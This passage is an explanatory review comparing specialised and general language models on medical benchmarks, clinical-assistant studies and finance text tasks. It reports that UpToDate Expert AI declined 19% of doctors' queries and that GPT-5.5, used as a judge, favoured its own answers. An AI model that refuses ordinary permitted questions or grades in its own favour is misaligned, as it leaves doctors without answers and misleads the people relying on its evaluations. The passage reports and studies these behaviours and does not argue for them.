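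The result shows that GPT-4 could use labelled exam questions better at run time than Med-PaLM 2 did through tuning and its own elaborate prompting. It does not show that tuning is useless, because the two systems have different base models and the comparison lacks two of the most informative scores, those of Med-PaLM 2 with Medprompt and GPT-4 after medical tuning. Nori and colleagues took Med-PaLM 2's scores from Google's paper. They expect that tuning and prompting might work well together.

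Neither Google nor Microsoft wrote MedQA, which removes one source of bias, but each put its effort into its own side of the comparison. Google took GPT-4's scores from a study that deliberately used simple prompts. Microsoft then spent months improving the prompts for GPT-4. This difference in effort partly explains why the lead changed hands.

### A reasoning model passes both

Google responded in 2024 with Med-Gemini, which it tuned on several medical datasets and gave access to web search. Med-Gemini scored 91.1%, 0.9 points above Medprompt. That is a difference of about 11 questions, which could easily be due to chance.

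In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a general model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) gave it a plain prompt without worked examples, and it scored 96.0%. Med-PaLM 2's lead had lasted about eight months, and Med-Gemini's less than a year. Google could presumably have tuned a reasoning model of its own for medicine, so these short leads are better evidence of how fast the base models improved than of what tuning could add to the newest one.

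o1-preview also changed the value of Medprompt's parts. Giving it five worked examples lowered its MedQA score significantly, although examples had helped GPT-4. Voting over several answers still helped, but it multiplied the cost. By the team's estimate, moving from 88% to 92% to 96% on the 1,273 questions cost roughly $5, $50 and $500, using GPT-4o with examples, GPT-4o with Medprompt, and o1-preview with five votes. Anyone who builds a product out of prompts for one model should retest them when the model changes, because some of the work may now do harm.

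Nori and colleagues also tested whether o1-preview was just remembering published questions. They used 275 questions from Japan's February 2024 medical licensing exam, held after the model's training data cutoff. In Japanese, o1-preview scored 98.2% and GPT-4o scored 92.7%, while human candidates typically need about 80% to pass. Memorising MedQA could not have produced that result, so o1-preview was good at medical exams, though some of its 96.0% on MedQA may still have come from contamination.

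By this point MedQA was becoming less useful for comparing models. Google's researchers had found that a small but notable share of its questions had wrong labels, missing information or ambiguous wording. A model that gives the right answer to a mislabelled question is marked wrong. Nori and colleagues thought that o1-preview might already have reached the highest score that a test with these flaws allows.

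### Darwin's perfect score in 2026

Developers still use MedQA. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks for language models, includes its English questions. On 8 September 2026, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that Darwin, a specialised model, had scored 100%. Its developer, OpenEvidence, makes an AI assistant for doctors. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly and three general models came close.

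These gaps are hard to judge as percentages, so the table converts them into numbers of questions. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can separate the two, and if the models were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of being the one that got such a question right. The last column gives the probability, on that assumption, of a split at least as one-sided as the one observed.

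| Model | Score | Questions wrong out of 660 | Probability if equal to Darwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | 100% | 0 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.7% | 2 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 5 | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 6 | 3% |

Darwin leads Claude Fable 5 by two questions, which is like two coin tosses landing the same way, and that happens half the time. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol looks firmer, but with three comparisons, a usual correction would require the probability of a gap that large arising by chance to be below about 1.7%. A model that gets one question in 220 wrong would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 660 questions, and Claude Fable 5's observed error rate is lower, at one in 330.

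The bigger problem is that both models' scores are at or near the maximum. Even if Darwin knew far more medicine than Claude Fable 5, it could beat it by at most two questions. Likewise, a general model that was better than Darwin could at most tie with it.

The standard test has 1,273 questions, and TechTarget does not explain where the 660 come from. If those 660 still include wrong labels, Darwin must have matched them to score 100%, which would suggest that it had seen the answers. If someone removed the mislabelled questions, the perfect score is more believable, but it isn't comparable with the 96.0% from 2024.

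Contamination is likely because the questions and answers have been public since 2020. When Google checked PaLM 2's training data in 2023, only 12 of the 1,273 test questions shared long passages with it, but a looser check for shorter passages flagged 11%. Google searched for the question text without the answers, so the results don't show how many answers the model had seen. Newer models have three more years of web text to train on, which could include the questions, and companies that build medical models have good reason to train them on medical exams.

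Spichak (2026) reports that OpenEvidence's co-founder, Daniel Nadler, complained of an "obvious data contamination issue" when a study used MedQA and another public benchmark to compare clinical assistants with general models. The company later advertised its own MedQA score. It had earlier announced a score of 100% on a different test, an official sample of the licensing exam. For that result, it left out every question with an image and made two changes to the data.

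The company's other results are more useful because they come from tests on which models can still improve, so a lead could reflect a real difference. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*, Darwin scored 72.8% on MedXpertQA, 82.7% on HealthBench Professional and 87.2% on NOHARM, ahead of the next-best models on each. However, OpenEvidence ran the comparisons itself, and people can only use Darwin by applying for access, so outsiders can't easily repeat them. TechTarget also doesn't name a base model for Darwin, so we don't know how much the medical adaptation contributed.

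### A medical model that did worse on medical terms

A new test that compares a tuned model with the general version of the same base model can give better evidence about tuning than a test that no longer separates models, even if the models are small. For example, in a September 2026 study by Keng and Sun, the general Llama-3.1-8B beat the medically tuned UltraMedical at defining medical terms and recognising jargon.

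Both tests come from patient records in which experts had marked terms that a reader with a seventh-grade education would not understand. In the definition test, the four wrong options were the definitions closest in meaning to the right one, with near-duplicates removed. The recognition test had 2,990 items, half of them jargon and half terms with an everyday meaning, such as "tablet" or "addiction".

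UltraMedical's mistakes were mostly ordinary terms that it labelled as jargon, while the general model missed real jargon on 196 of the 197 items that it got wrong and UltraMedical got right. A hospital that wanted to flag every difficult word might therefore prefer UltraMedical, despite its lower total score.

Reweighting UltraMedical's components raised its recognition score by 3 points, to 56.1%. The change fixed 270 false alarms but caused 146 new misses. The general model scored 57.8% after the same reweighting, slightly lower than before, and the remaining difference between the two models is small enough to be due to chance.

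They also looked for components that help the general model recognise jargon in both medicine and materials science, and found nine that mattered little for ordinary reading comprehension. The model therefore seems to have some ability to spot technical language before any medical tuning, which would leave less for the tuning to add.

The comparison covers one pair of models with 8 billion parameters each, and other researchers chose UltraMedical's training data and method. Keng and Sun tried to train their own medical version, but the results were not reliable enough to use. A different tuning recipe might have helped, and the study doesn't show whether a much larger medical model such as Darwin has the same weakness.

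## Clinical assistants: studies from 2026 that reached opposite conclusions

Unlike exam questions, many of the questions that come up in a doctor's working day have no agreed answer. Many doctors now take those questions to a clinical assistant, a chatbot that searches medical papers and guidelines and writes an answer from what it finds. Two of the best known are OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, from the publisher Wolters Kluwer. In the summer of 2026, three research groups published comparisons between such assistants and general models. One found the general models better, and two found the assistants better.

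The makers of OpenEvidence and UpToDate do not disclose which language models their products run on. The studies can therefore measure only the overall performance gap between an assistant and a general model, not how much the medical adaptation added.

### General models ahead: the NYU study

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, tested both assistants against GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the group work at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. They drew 500 questions at random from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built from 5,000 realistic health conversations. In HealthBench, the model being tested answers the last message, and a language model scores the answer against a rubric that doctors helped to write. The general models had higher average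 scores on both tests.

*Nature Medicine* published a revised version on 12 June 2026, under the title *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. The team had replaced the general models with newer ones and added a third test of real questions from doctors. In the table, the MedQA and HealthBench scores come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The scores on the doctors' questions come from the *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports and the authors' replies.

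| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | | | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

Claude, one of the three general models, beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500 on MedQA, which is weak evidence that it is better. The gaps on HealthBench were much larger, and even the lowest-scoring general model was about 14 points ahead of OpenEvidence.

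For the third test, the team sampled 100 queries that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's private version of GPT during routine care. Twelve US doctors scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three doctors rated each answer, for a total of 1,800 ratings across six systems. The sixth system was Google's AI Overview, the free summary that appears above search results, and it scored about the same as the two clinical assistants.

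All 12 doctors ranked the general models above the clinical assistants overall, but they often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance, was only 0.10 to 0.20. The doctors usually differed by one point on the four-point scale. The averages are therefore much more informative than any one rating.

UpToDate's score depends on how one treats refusals. It declined to answer 19% of the queries, while the general models declined 1–3%. If the raters gave each refusal the lowest mark, UpToDate's other answers averaged about 3.7, as good as Gemini's. Refusing is a different fault from giving a bad answer, though a doctor who needs an answer will still count it against the product.

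OpenEvidence's lowest mark was 2.84 for clarity, and the team concluded that it had a communication problem rather than a knowledge problem. If the overall score is the plain average of the four marks, a clarity mark of 3.55 would have raised OpenEvidence's score to about 3.42 and closed more than half of its gap to Claude. But the team's tally of problems in low-scoring answers points to more than clarity. OpenEvidence received 13 of the 18 notes about disorganised answers, and also 12 of the 33 about missing safety-critical information, compared with 10 for the three general models combined. This is weak evidence, because the notes were optional and the team chose the categories afterwards. The doctors also flagged harmful content and invented claims directly, and the six systems did not differ significantly in those flags.

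### The referees' objections

The third test exists because of peer review. According to the *Peer Review File*, one referee thought the first version had fundamental flaws. OpenAI had built HealthBench, an OpenAI model was the only grader, and an OpenAI model came first. The referee also objected that the team had typed questions into the clinical assistants through a browser but had queried the general models through an API, which lets a program send questions to a model directly. The referee's other objections were that both public tests could have been in the general models' training data, and that the paper drew conclusions about two categories from only two assistants and three general models.

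The authors replaced the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and dropped the statistical comparison of categories. They answered the contamination objection by pointing to the 100 private queries, which no developer could have trained on. They kept browser access because the assistants offered no public API, and listed this as a limitation.

The referee still objected to the grading because the three judges were also contestants, and told the authors, "We are being played by the tech companies." The authors agreed to describe the doctors' ratings as their main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary. They declined to make the answers equal in length or format, saying doctors would see those differences in practice.

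The other referee argued that public benchmarks partly measure how new a model is. Developers update general models more often than medical ones, and a newer model is more likely to have had the questions in its training data. The referee also suggested that tuned models could regain the advantage if progress in general models slowed. The authors accepted both points. They also deleted a sentence predicting that the distinction between clinical and general models might become artificial, and limited their claim to "particular tasks".

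### OpenEvidence ahead: 620 queries from its own users

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reached the opposite result later in June. They compared OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June. Claude Opus 4.6 had lightly reworded the questions to protect privacy. Each of 149 practising US doctors saw questions from their own specialty, with unlabelled answers from two of the four systems side by side. For each pair, they chose the better answer on five dimensions or called the two about equal.

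The main measure is the win difference. For two systems A and B it is

win difference = share of comparisons where A is better − share where B is better

The win difference runs from −100 to +100 points, and zero means that wins and losses balance. For example, the doctors rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, less accurate in 14.7%, and about equal in 40.3%, so OpenEvidence's win difference against GPT-5.5 is +30.3 points. A system's overall figure is its average win difference against the other three. The table gives these averages for the main analysis, in which the doctors saw the text of the answers without citations.

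| Dimension | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

The accuracy ratings mostly show which answer looked right to a specialist. The median comparison took 127 seconds, in which a doctor had to read two answers and judge them five times, and that is too short to check many facts. OpenEvidence's win difference of +24.7 on accuracy therefore does not mean that its answers contained 24.7% fewer errors. Counting only "much better" and "much worse" ratings shrinks that lead to +9.6.

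OpenEvidence's lead on source quality is odd, because these doctors saw no citations. Some answers name the guideline they rely on, which could explain part of the lead. Doctors who liked an answer may also have marked it up on every dimension. When a separate group of doctors did see citations, OpenEvidence's lead rose to +59.3 on source quality and +59.7 on verifiability.

Answer length mattered too. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and its accuracy score was −23.2 in those, against +2.1 when its answer was longer. A prompt asking for fuller answers might have improved its position a good deal, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they did little to tune the prompts. OpenEvidence's accuracy score was still +17.2 when its answer was the shorter one, so length does not explain its lead.

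### Clinical assistants ahead on potential harm

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, instead measured how much harm could result if a doctor simply followed the system's recommendations. The July 2026 version covers four clinical assistants. The cases come from Stanford Health Care, where primary care doctors send written questions to specialists. The team chose 100 cases across ten specialties and made ten variants of each by changing details that should not affect the advice.

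For each case, the team listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. A system makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. Errors on actions rated 1 or 9 are potentially severe, but count as severe only if all three doctors agreed.

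The overall score combines two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of a system's recommended actions that the doctors thought appropriate, and recall, R, is the share of the appropriate actions that the system recommended. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

with mild, moderate and severe items weighted 1, 8 and 24. Missing one critical action therefore costs as much as missing 24 minor ones. Almost every system had lower recall than precision, and omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors.

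In a *STAT News* article, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, Palmer (2026) names the four assistants as OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. They made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the other models. A buyer can choose the best general model, so the upper end of the second range matters little. But even the best one, at 8.9%, made such errors more than one and a half times as often as the worst clinical assistant. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

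The test rewards thorough answers, so the prompt matters. Wu and colleagues found that instructions asking for complete recommendations helped the general models but made the clinical assistants worse, probably because the assistants already have similar instructions. As a group, the four assistants still beat the four best general models under all three prompts the team tried. Their performance also dropped less when irrelevant details changed.

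However, this lead may be recent. One of the *Nature Medicine* referees described the NOHARM results as of December 2025 as a win for a medical system by "a very narrow margin". The clinical assistants' lead seems to have grown in the first half of 2026, although the test and the set of systems compared also changed.

### How the designs differ

The three studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

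| | Vishwanath and colleagues, published version | Feng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues, July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | MedQA, HealthBench, 100 queries to a hospital's GPT service | 620 queries to OpenEvidence, 187 HealthBench questions | 100 written consultations with specialists, plus variants |
| Clinical assistants | OpenEvidence, UpToDate | OpenEvidence | OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss, Glass Health |
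| Date of the assistants' answers | September 2025 to February 2026 | June 2026 | May to June 2026 |
| Access to the assistants | Browser, by hand | API | API |
| Form of rating | Each answer alone | Answers in pairs | Each answer against a list of actions |
| Raters | AI judges for HealthBench, 12 doctors for real queries | 149 doctors | AI judge applying ratings by 29 doctors |
| Specialists matched to topic | No known matching | Yes | Yes, at least two of the three doctors per case |
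| Who collected the data | The researchers | OpenEvidence | The researchers |
| Ahead | General models | OpenEvidence | Clinical assistants |

### Where the questions came from

If doctors send each question to the tool they expect to handle it best, a sample of questions from one tool's records will favour that tool. The NYU queries came from people who chose to ask GPT, and Feng's came from people who chose to ask OpenEvidence. In both cases, the system or family of systems that originally received the questions did well.

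Adam Rodman, a doctor and a senior author on NOHARM, told Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as drug doses and takes tricky cases to a general model. If many doctors do the same, OpenEvidence's records contain a lot of lookups. Feng's team also removed follow-up questions and requests for translation, documentation or summaries, tasks that doctors might well give to a general chatbot.

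Eric Oermann, the senior author of the NYU study, told Palmer that the NYU doctors' questions were short and that those in Feng's study were far longer. Length is unlikely to fully explain the opposite results, though. Feng and colleagues printed a random sample of 20 questions, and none is longer than about 30 words, including one that reads "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease".

HealthBench is a partial check on the effect of question source, because both teams used it and neither drew it from its own records. In Feng's study, OpenEvidence still led on all five dimensions, but by less, with its accuracy lead falling from +24.7 to +14.1. The source of the questions may therefore account for part of OpenEvidence's lead, but the two figures' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the drop could be chance. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence finished about 25 points behind GPT-5.2 on questions from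 the same benchmark, so something other than the questions must explain a disagreement that large.

NOHARM used questions that doctors had sent to human specialists, not questions from either side's product, so there is no obvious reason they would favour one kind of AI. This makes the clinical assistants' win on NOHARM harder to dismiss than either of the other results.

### Product versions and access

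The choice of general models does not by itself explain the reversal, because both the NYU team and Feng's team tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat OpenEvidence on the NYU queries and lost to it on Feng's. But OpenEvidence had changed. The NYU doctors rated its answers from February 2026, Feng's doctors rated answers from June, and the company does not give its product version numbers.

The NYU study's MedQA and HealthBench results are even more out of date for the clinical assistants. The *Peer Review File* shows that the team collected the assistants' answers between September and November 2025 but tested the general models in February 2026. GPT-5.2 did not yet exist when the team queried OpenEvidence. The assistants' MedQA scores are identical in the first and published versions of the study, so the team evidently updated the general models' results and kept the assistants' old answers.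 Usually a new specialised model is compared with an old general one, but here the bias favoured the general models.

Avoiding this would have taken a lot of work, because somebody at NYU had to type in every question and copy out every answer by hand, while a script could rerun the general models. Anyone who compares a product without an API to one with an API will be tempted to skip that work.

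Browser access may also have lowered the assistants' scores directly. Wu and colleagues tested several clinical products both by hand and through an API, using the 100 base cases, and the manual scores were lower in every comparison. This is the best available evidence that the method of access matters, but the manual tests took place in April and May and the API tests in May and June, so some products may have improved in between. One company said it had been in the middle of an update and asked for a repeat.

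Feng and colleagues used OpenEvidence's API because copying answers from a web page can damage the formatting or cut off text. Such errors would hurt clarity most, and OpenEvidence did worst on clarity in the NYU study.

Which method is fairer depends on the question. Most doctors use these assistants in a browser or an app, so a browser test is closer to what they get, if the copying is accurate. But a fair browser test would also query ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through their own websites. The NYU authors replied that hospitals often use general models through an API but cannot use the clinical assistants that way. None of the three studies tested every system both ways.

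### Who rated the answers

The NYU panel had only 12 doctors, and Feng and colleagues point out that they came from one institution and were not known to be matched to topics. A cardiologist reading an answer about skin disease can judge whether it is clear and sounds sensible, but may miss that it relies on an outdated guideline. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that such general ratings would favour the big general models because they are more fluent and conversational. On this view, specialists would be more likely to reward the accurate answer, and Feng's specialists preferred OpenEvidence.

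A different problem with Feng's raters is that they were a small fraction of the doctors invited. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors, of whom 214 responded and 149 (1.2%) finished. Doctors who take the time to answer a survey from OpenEvidence may not resemble those who don't. About half of the raters had OpenEvidence accounts and may have recognised its style even with the names hidden.

OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was +33.8 among raters who had an account and +22.6 among those who had never had one, so familiarity may well have added to the lead but was not its only cause. This comparison doesn't cover the doctors who ignored the email, and nobody knows what they would have preferred.

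Doctors who compare two answers side by side have to choose one, even when they might have given both a 3 if rating them separately. They can also easily see which answer is longer. These effects should change the apparent size of the gap between systems more than which system comes out ahead, but no one has had the same doctors rate the same answers both ways.

The doctors in Feng's study did not agree with each other much more closely than the NYU panel did. On a five-step scale, two doctors who rated the same pair were within one step of each other about three-quarters of the time. After adjustment for chance, agreement was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the dimensions and only 0.09 on verifiability. A different panel could have a quite different average preference, particularly if its members worked in other specialties or hospitals.

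NOHARM relies less on general impressions. Its doctors rated individual actions before the scoring, and their ratings of clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time. However, a list of actions gives little information about whether an answer is easy to read or well sourced. The AI grader also often counted an action as missing if an answer implied it without stating it, which favours systems that spell everything out.

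### AI judges that prefer their own answers

AI judges produced the HealthBench scores in the NYU study and the final scores in NOHARM. Feng's data show why such scores need caution. Feng and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the same pairs of unnamed answers that the doctors had seen and asked for the same five judgments.

As a judge, GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. The doctors had placed it last on every dimension. The team compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 when two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and −1 when they reverse every pair. Averaged over the five dimensions, tau between the doctors and the AI judge was −0.20 for GPT-5.5, +0.27 for Claude and +0.47 for Gemini. A jury combining all three had a tau of −0.07. The AI judges also gave more extreme verdicts than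 the doctors.

This supports the referee who distrusted the NYU team's panel of judges, since its members came from the same three companies. Majority voting dilutes one judge's preference for itself, but all three may favour the style of large general models. Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer Health, told Palmer that AI graders "tend to reward family resemblance".

Yet Feng's AI judges generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best, and the doctors chose OpenEvidence. Any bias the AI judges shared toward general models was too weak to hide its lead there, so it is hard to blame the whole HealthBench gap in the NYU study on the judges. The change of judges between the NYU study's two versions also suggests this, because it affected the scores much more than the order. OpenEvidence's HealthBench score fell from 74.3 to 62.6, apparently with the same answers,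 and the best general model stayed more than 20 points ahead.

Two Google models graded the answers in NOHARM. Wu and colleagues compared them with three doctors on 1,410 decisions and found agreement of 0.80, slightly higher than the 0.78 between the doctors. Deciding whether an answer recommends a urine test depends less on the grader's taste than deciding which of two answers is more useful. Any remaining preference for general models would have lowered the clinical assistants' scores, but they still won.

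### Who ran the studies, and the dispute over them

Palmer reports that OpenEvidence approached Feng's group three days after the *Nature Medicine* article came out, and that the results were public less than two weeks later. The company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the doctors. Feng's group has no affiliation with OpenEvidence. It agreed the data collection plan with the company, wrote the statistical plan in advance and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. It also published the questions, answers and ratings, so anyone can recruit other doctors to rate the same answers.

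These precautions protect the analysis, but they cannot correct for the company's choice to commission a comparison on questions from its own service, which is a clear example of the task filter. The company also had a strong reason to want another comparison because it had just lost a public one.

Spichak reports that OpenEvidence accused the NYU authors of "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws" and wrote to the editors of *Nature Medicine* to demand a retraction and a public apology. The company said the NYU authors had asked for API access to power a competing in-house medical AI, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after OpenEvidence declined. Oermann replied that the authors stood by the study and had disclosed their interests as the journal and their institution required, but declined to say more.

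Vishwanath and colleagues submitted the paper on 1 December 2025, more than six months before it appeared, but Spichak gives no date for the alleged request, so the request could still have come first. The December 2025 version discloses that Oermann had equity in three companies and consulted for Google, which makes one of the winning models, but it does not mention a request to OpenEvidence. It is for the journal to decide whether such a request would count as a conflict of interest that the authors should have disclosed.

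OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that the study compared models trained on the test answers with one whose makers had chosen to leave them out. That is a fair objection to the MedQA and HealthBench results, but it does not apply to the 100 private queries, on which the general models also won. OpenEvidence objected to those queries too, because the authors had not explained how they selected them and NYU was developing its own clinical model. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. The authors have released the scoring rubric and some example questions, but not the full set, so nobody else can check whether the sample was typical. OpenEvidence later promoted Darwin's MedQA score, which is hard to reconcile with its complaint about test answers in training data.

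In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues also disclose that their first author is a paid consultant for Google DeepMind and Meta, and that two of the senior authors consult for Google. These ties do not explain the result, because the clinical assistants beat the general models. A more plausible source of bias is that the companies decided whether to take part. The team first tested products by hand and showed each company its own results, and some companies then provided an API. UpToDate is not among the four assistants in the main results. Its publisher, Wolters Kluwer, told Palmer that it reviews research requests carefully and wants to work with researchers. If companies with weak products were more likely to stay out, the four are a favourable sample of clinical assistants.

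Companies also publicised the parts of NOHARM that suited them. Doximity advertised that it had outranked OpenEvidence, although the differences between the four assistants were too small to rule out chance. OpenEvidence (2026) said in a press release that doctors in the study chose its product more often than all other AI chatbots combined. This refers to a part of NOHARM in which doctors could use any tool they liked, so it shows that OpenEvidence is popular but not that its answers are better.

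Wu and colleagues also tested what happens when doctors use AI to write a plan, which the other comparisons leave out. They had 101 doctors each work through six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they wanted. The doctors wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but they often left out its good advice and still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. If doctors ignore much of what an assistant tells them, a difference of a few points between two assistants may matter less to patients than how the doctors use them. None of the three studies measured patient outcomes.

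### A specialised model trained on hospital records

The NYU group has also published evidence in favour of specialising. *Generalist foundation models are not clinical enough for hospital operations*, published in November 2025, a month before the first version of the comparison, found that the specialised model did better on tasks built from the hospital system's private data. In the *Peer Review File*, the group cites this paper as the opposing view to its own result and calls for more tests that use a hospital's own operational tasks and predictions.

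The two findings are compatible. OpenEvidence and UpToDate draw mostly on medical literature and guidelines. General models have also been trained on much of this material or can find it through web search, which the NYU team gave them. But no general model has been trained on NYU's patient records. Bridgewater's advantage similarly rested on private judgments. TechTarget reports that the NYU researchers suggest hospitals build their own models from institutional data and use general models alongside them for less sensitive tasks.

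The hospital result has the weakness of any test run by a model's own developer. NYU owned the data, trained the model and set the tasks, and other researchers cannot easily repeat the work because the records are private. But that privacy also means the developers of GPT and Claude cannot have trained on the answers, which is a common problem in other tests.

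## Labelling and extracting text: finance in 2023, relation extraction in 2026

Bloomberg, like NYU, had text that developers of general models could not easily get. Its analysts have collected financial documents for about forty years, and in March 2023 the company presented BloombergGPT, a language model trained partly on that archive. Other researchers were training much smaller models, each for one labelling task, such as deciding whether a news sentence is good or bad for investors. General models overtook BloombergGPT almost immediately, but some of the small models still lead on their own tasks.

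### BloombergGPT and the rivals in its own paper

*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50.6 billion parameters. About 51% of its training text was financial, mostly web pages, with some news, company filings and press releases. The rest was general text such as Wikipedia, books and computer code. Bloomberg trained the model from scratch, so there is no base model to compare it with to see what the financial text added.

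The final training run took about 53 days on 512 chips. According to *FinGPT* (2023), a paper from a rival open-source project, the run cost about $2.67 million, and a model like this goes out of date quickly because financial markets keep changing.

Bloomberg's team compared BloombergGPT with three open general models: GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), OPT (66 billion) and BLOOM (176 billion). On five public finance tasks, BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 points and BLOOM, the best rival, averaged 54.4. BloombergGPT came first on four of the tasks and lost the fifth by 0.2 points. On five of Bloomberg's internal sentiment datasets, it averaged 62.5 points, against 35.8 for the best rival.

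To make the comparison fairer, the team gave every model the same prompts and chose the number of worked examples that gave the best average across all the models. But it could not access GPT-3, so it did not run that model. It also left out published scores for small models tuned on these tasks, because their makers had tested them differently. The paper therefore limits its claims to large language models.

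Some of the internal scores also look too low for a working model. On a three-label task using company news, the three general models scored between 14 and 21, while random guessing would be expected to score at least 33 on the same measure. The general models probably failed to follow the task in the format Bloomberg used, so BloombergGPT's lead of almost 59 points there is poor evidence of how well they understood the news.

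### GPT-4 and the small tuned models

OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested it on eight finance datasets in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* and copied BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper. The last column of the table gives the best model tuned for the task.

| Task | Dataset | BloombergGPT | GPT-4, best prompt | Tuned model |
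|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of news sentences | Financial PhraseBank | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a named company or topic | FiQA | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Sentiment of tweets about stocks | TweetFinSent | | 72.1 | 72.0 |
| Tagging headlines about gold prices | Headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | NER | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Relations between names in company filings | REFinD | | 46.9 | 56.3 |
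| Calculations from company reports | FinQA | | 78.0 | 68.9 |
| The same, as a conversation | ConvFinQA | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT by 4 to 35 points on four of the five tasks both were tested on, and lost only at finding names. The comparison is rough because the two teams made their own test splits for some datasets and used different versions of the headlines data, but these differences can't plausibly explain gaps of more than 30 points.

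The tuned models also beat BloombergGPT on all five shared tasks. If Bloomberg had included such models in its comparison, BloombergGPT would probably have lost all four of its first places. The tuned models had the advantage of training on many labelled examples of each task, while BloombergGPT was given at most 20 in its prompt. Still, a bank that wanted to sort headlines in 2023 would have done better with a small tuned model than with BloombergGPT.

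The tuned models roughly matched GPT-4 on sentiment, beat it on headlines, names and relations, and did worse on the two sets of calculations. Li and colleagues suggest that general models' training helps little with tasks that need structured output, such as labelling each word in a sentence. Another likely reason is that the right label, unlike the answer to a calculation, often depends on who wrote the test.

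Bloomberg's team illustrates this with an invented headline, "Bloomberg: Mr. Musk adds new features to Twitter and comments on China". Annotators have to decide whether to tag the news agency, whether the name is "Musk" or "Mr. Musk", whether Twitter is a company or a product, and whether China is a place or an organisation. None of these decisions is obviously right, and a model cannot predict which ones the annotators made.

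The name-finding results fit this explanation. The best model was a conditional random field, an old statistical method that labels each word based partly on the labels around it. It scored 82.7 after training on similar financial agreements but only 17.2 after training on general text. GPT-4 scored 36.1 with no examples and 56.7 with 20, so the examples taught it a lot about what the annotators wanted, but not enough to match the conditional random field.

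### Finance since then

All of these models are old. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (Bisharat and Hean, 2026) is the most recent comparison by researchers with no apparent stake in the models. It tested 12 methods on the 2,264 PhraseBank sentences that all the annotators had labelled the same way. Two finance models scored 99.7% and 99.9%, but their makers had tuned them on PhraseBank, so those scores partly reflect training on the test sentences.

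A fairer comparison uses FinBERT-Tone, a finance model that was not trained on PhraseBank. It scored 91.7%, while Qwen 2.5, a general model with 3 billion parameters and no tuning for the task, scored 92.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Other small general models scored lower, from 73.0% for Gemma 3 to 88.7% for Mistral. Bisharat and Hean also tried Claude, which did about as well as the open general models.

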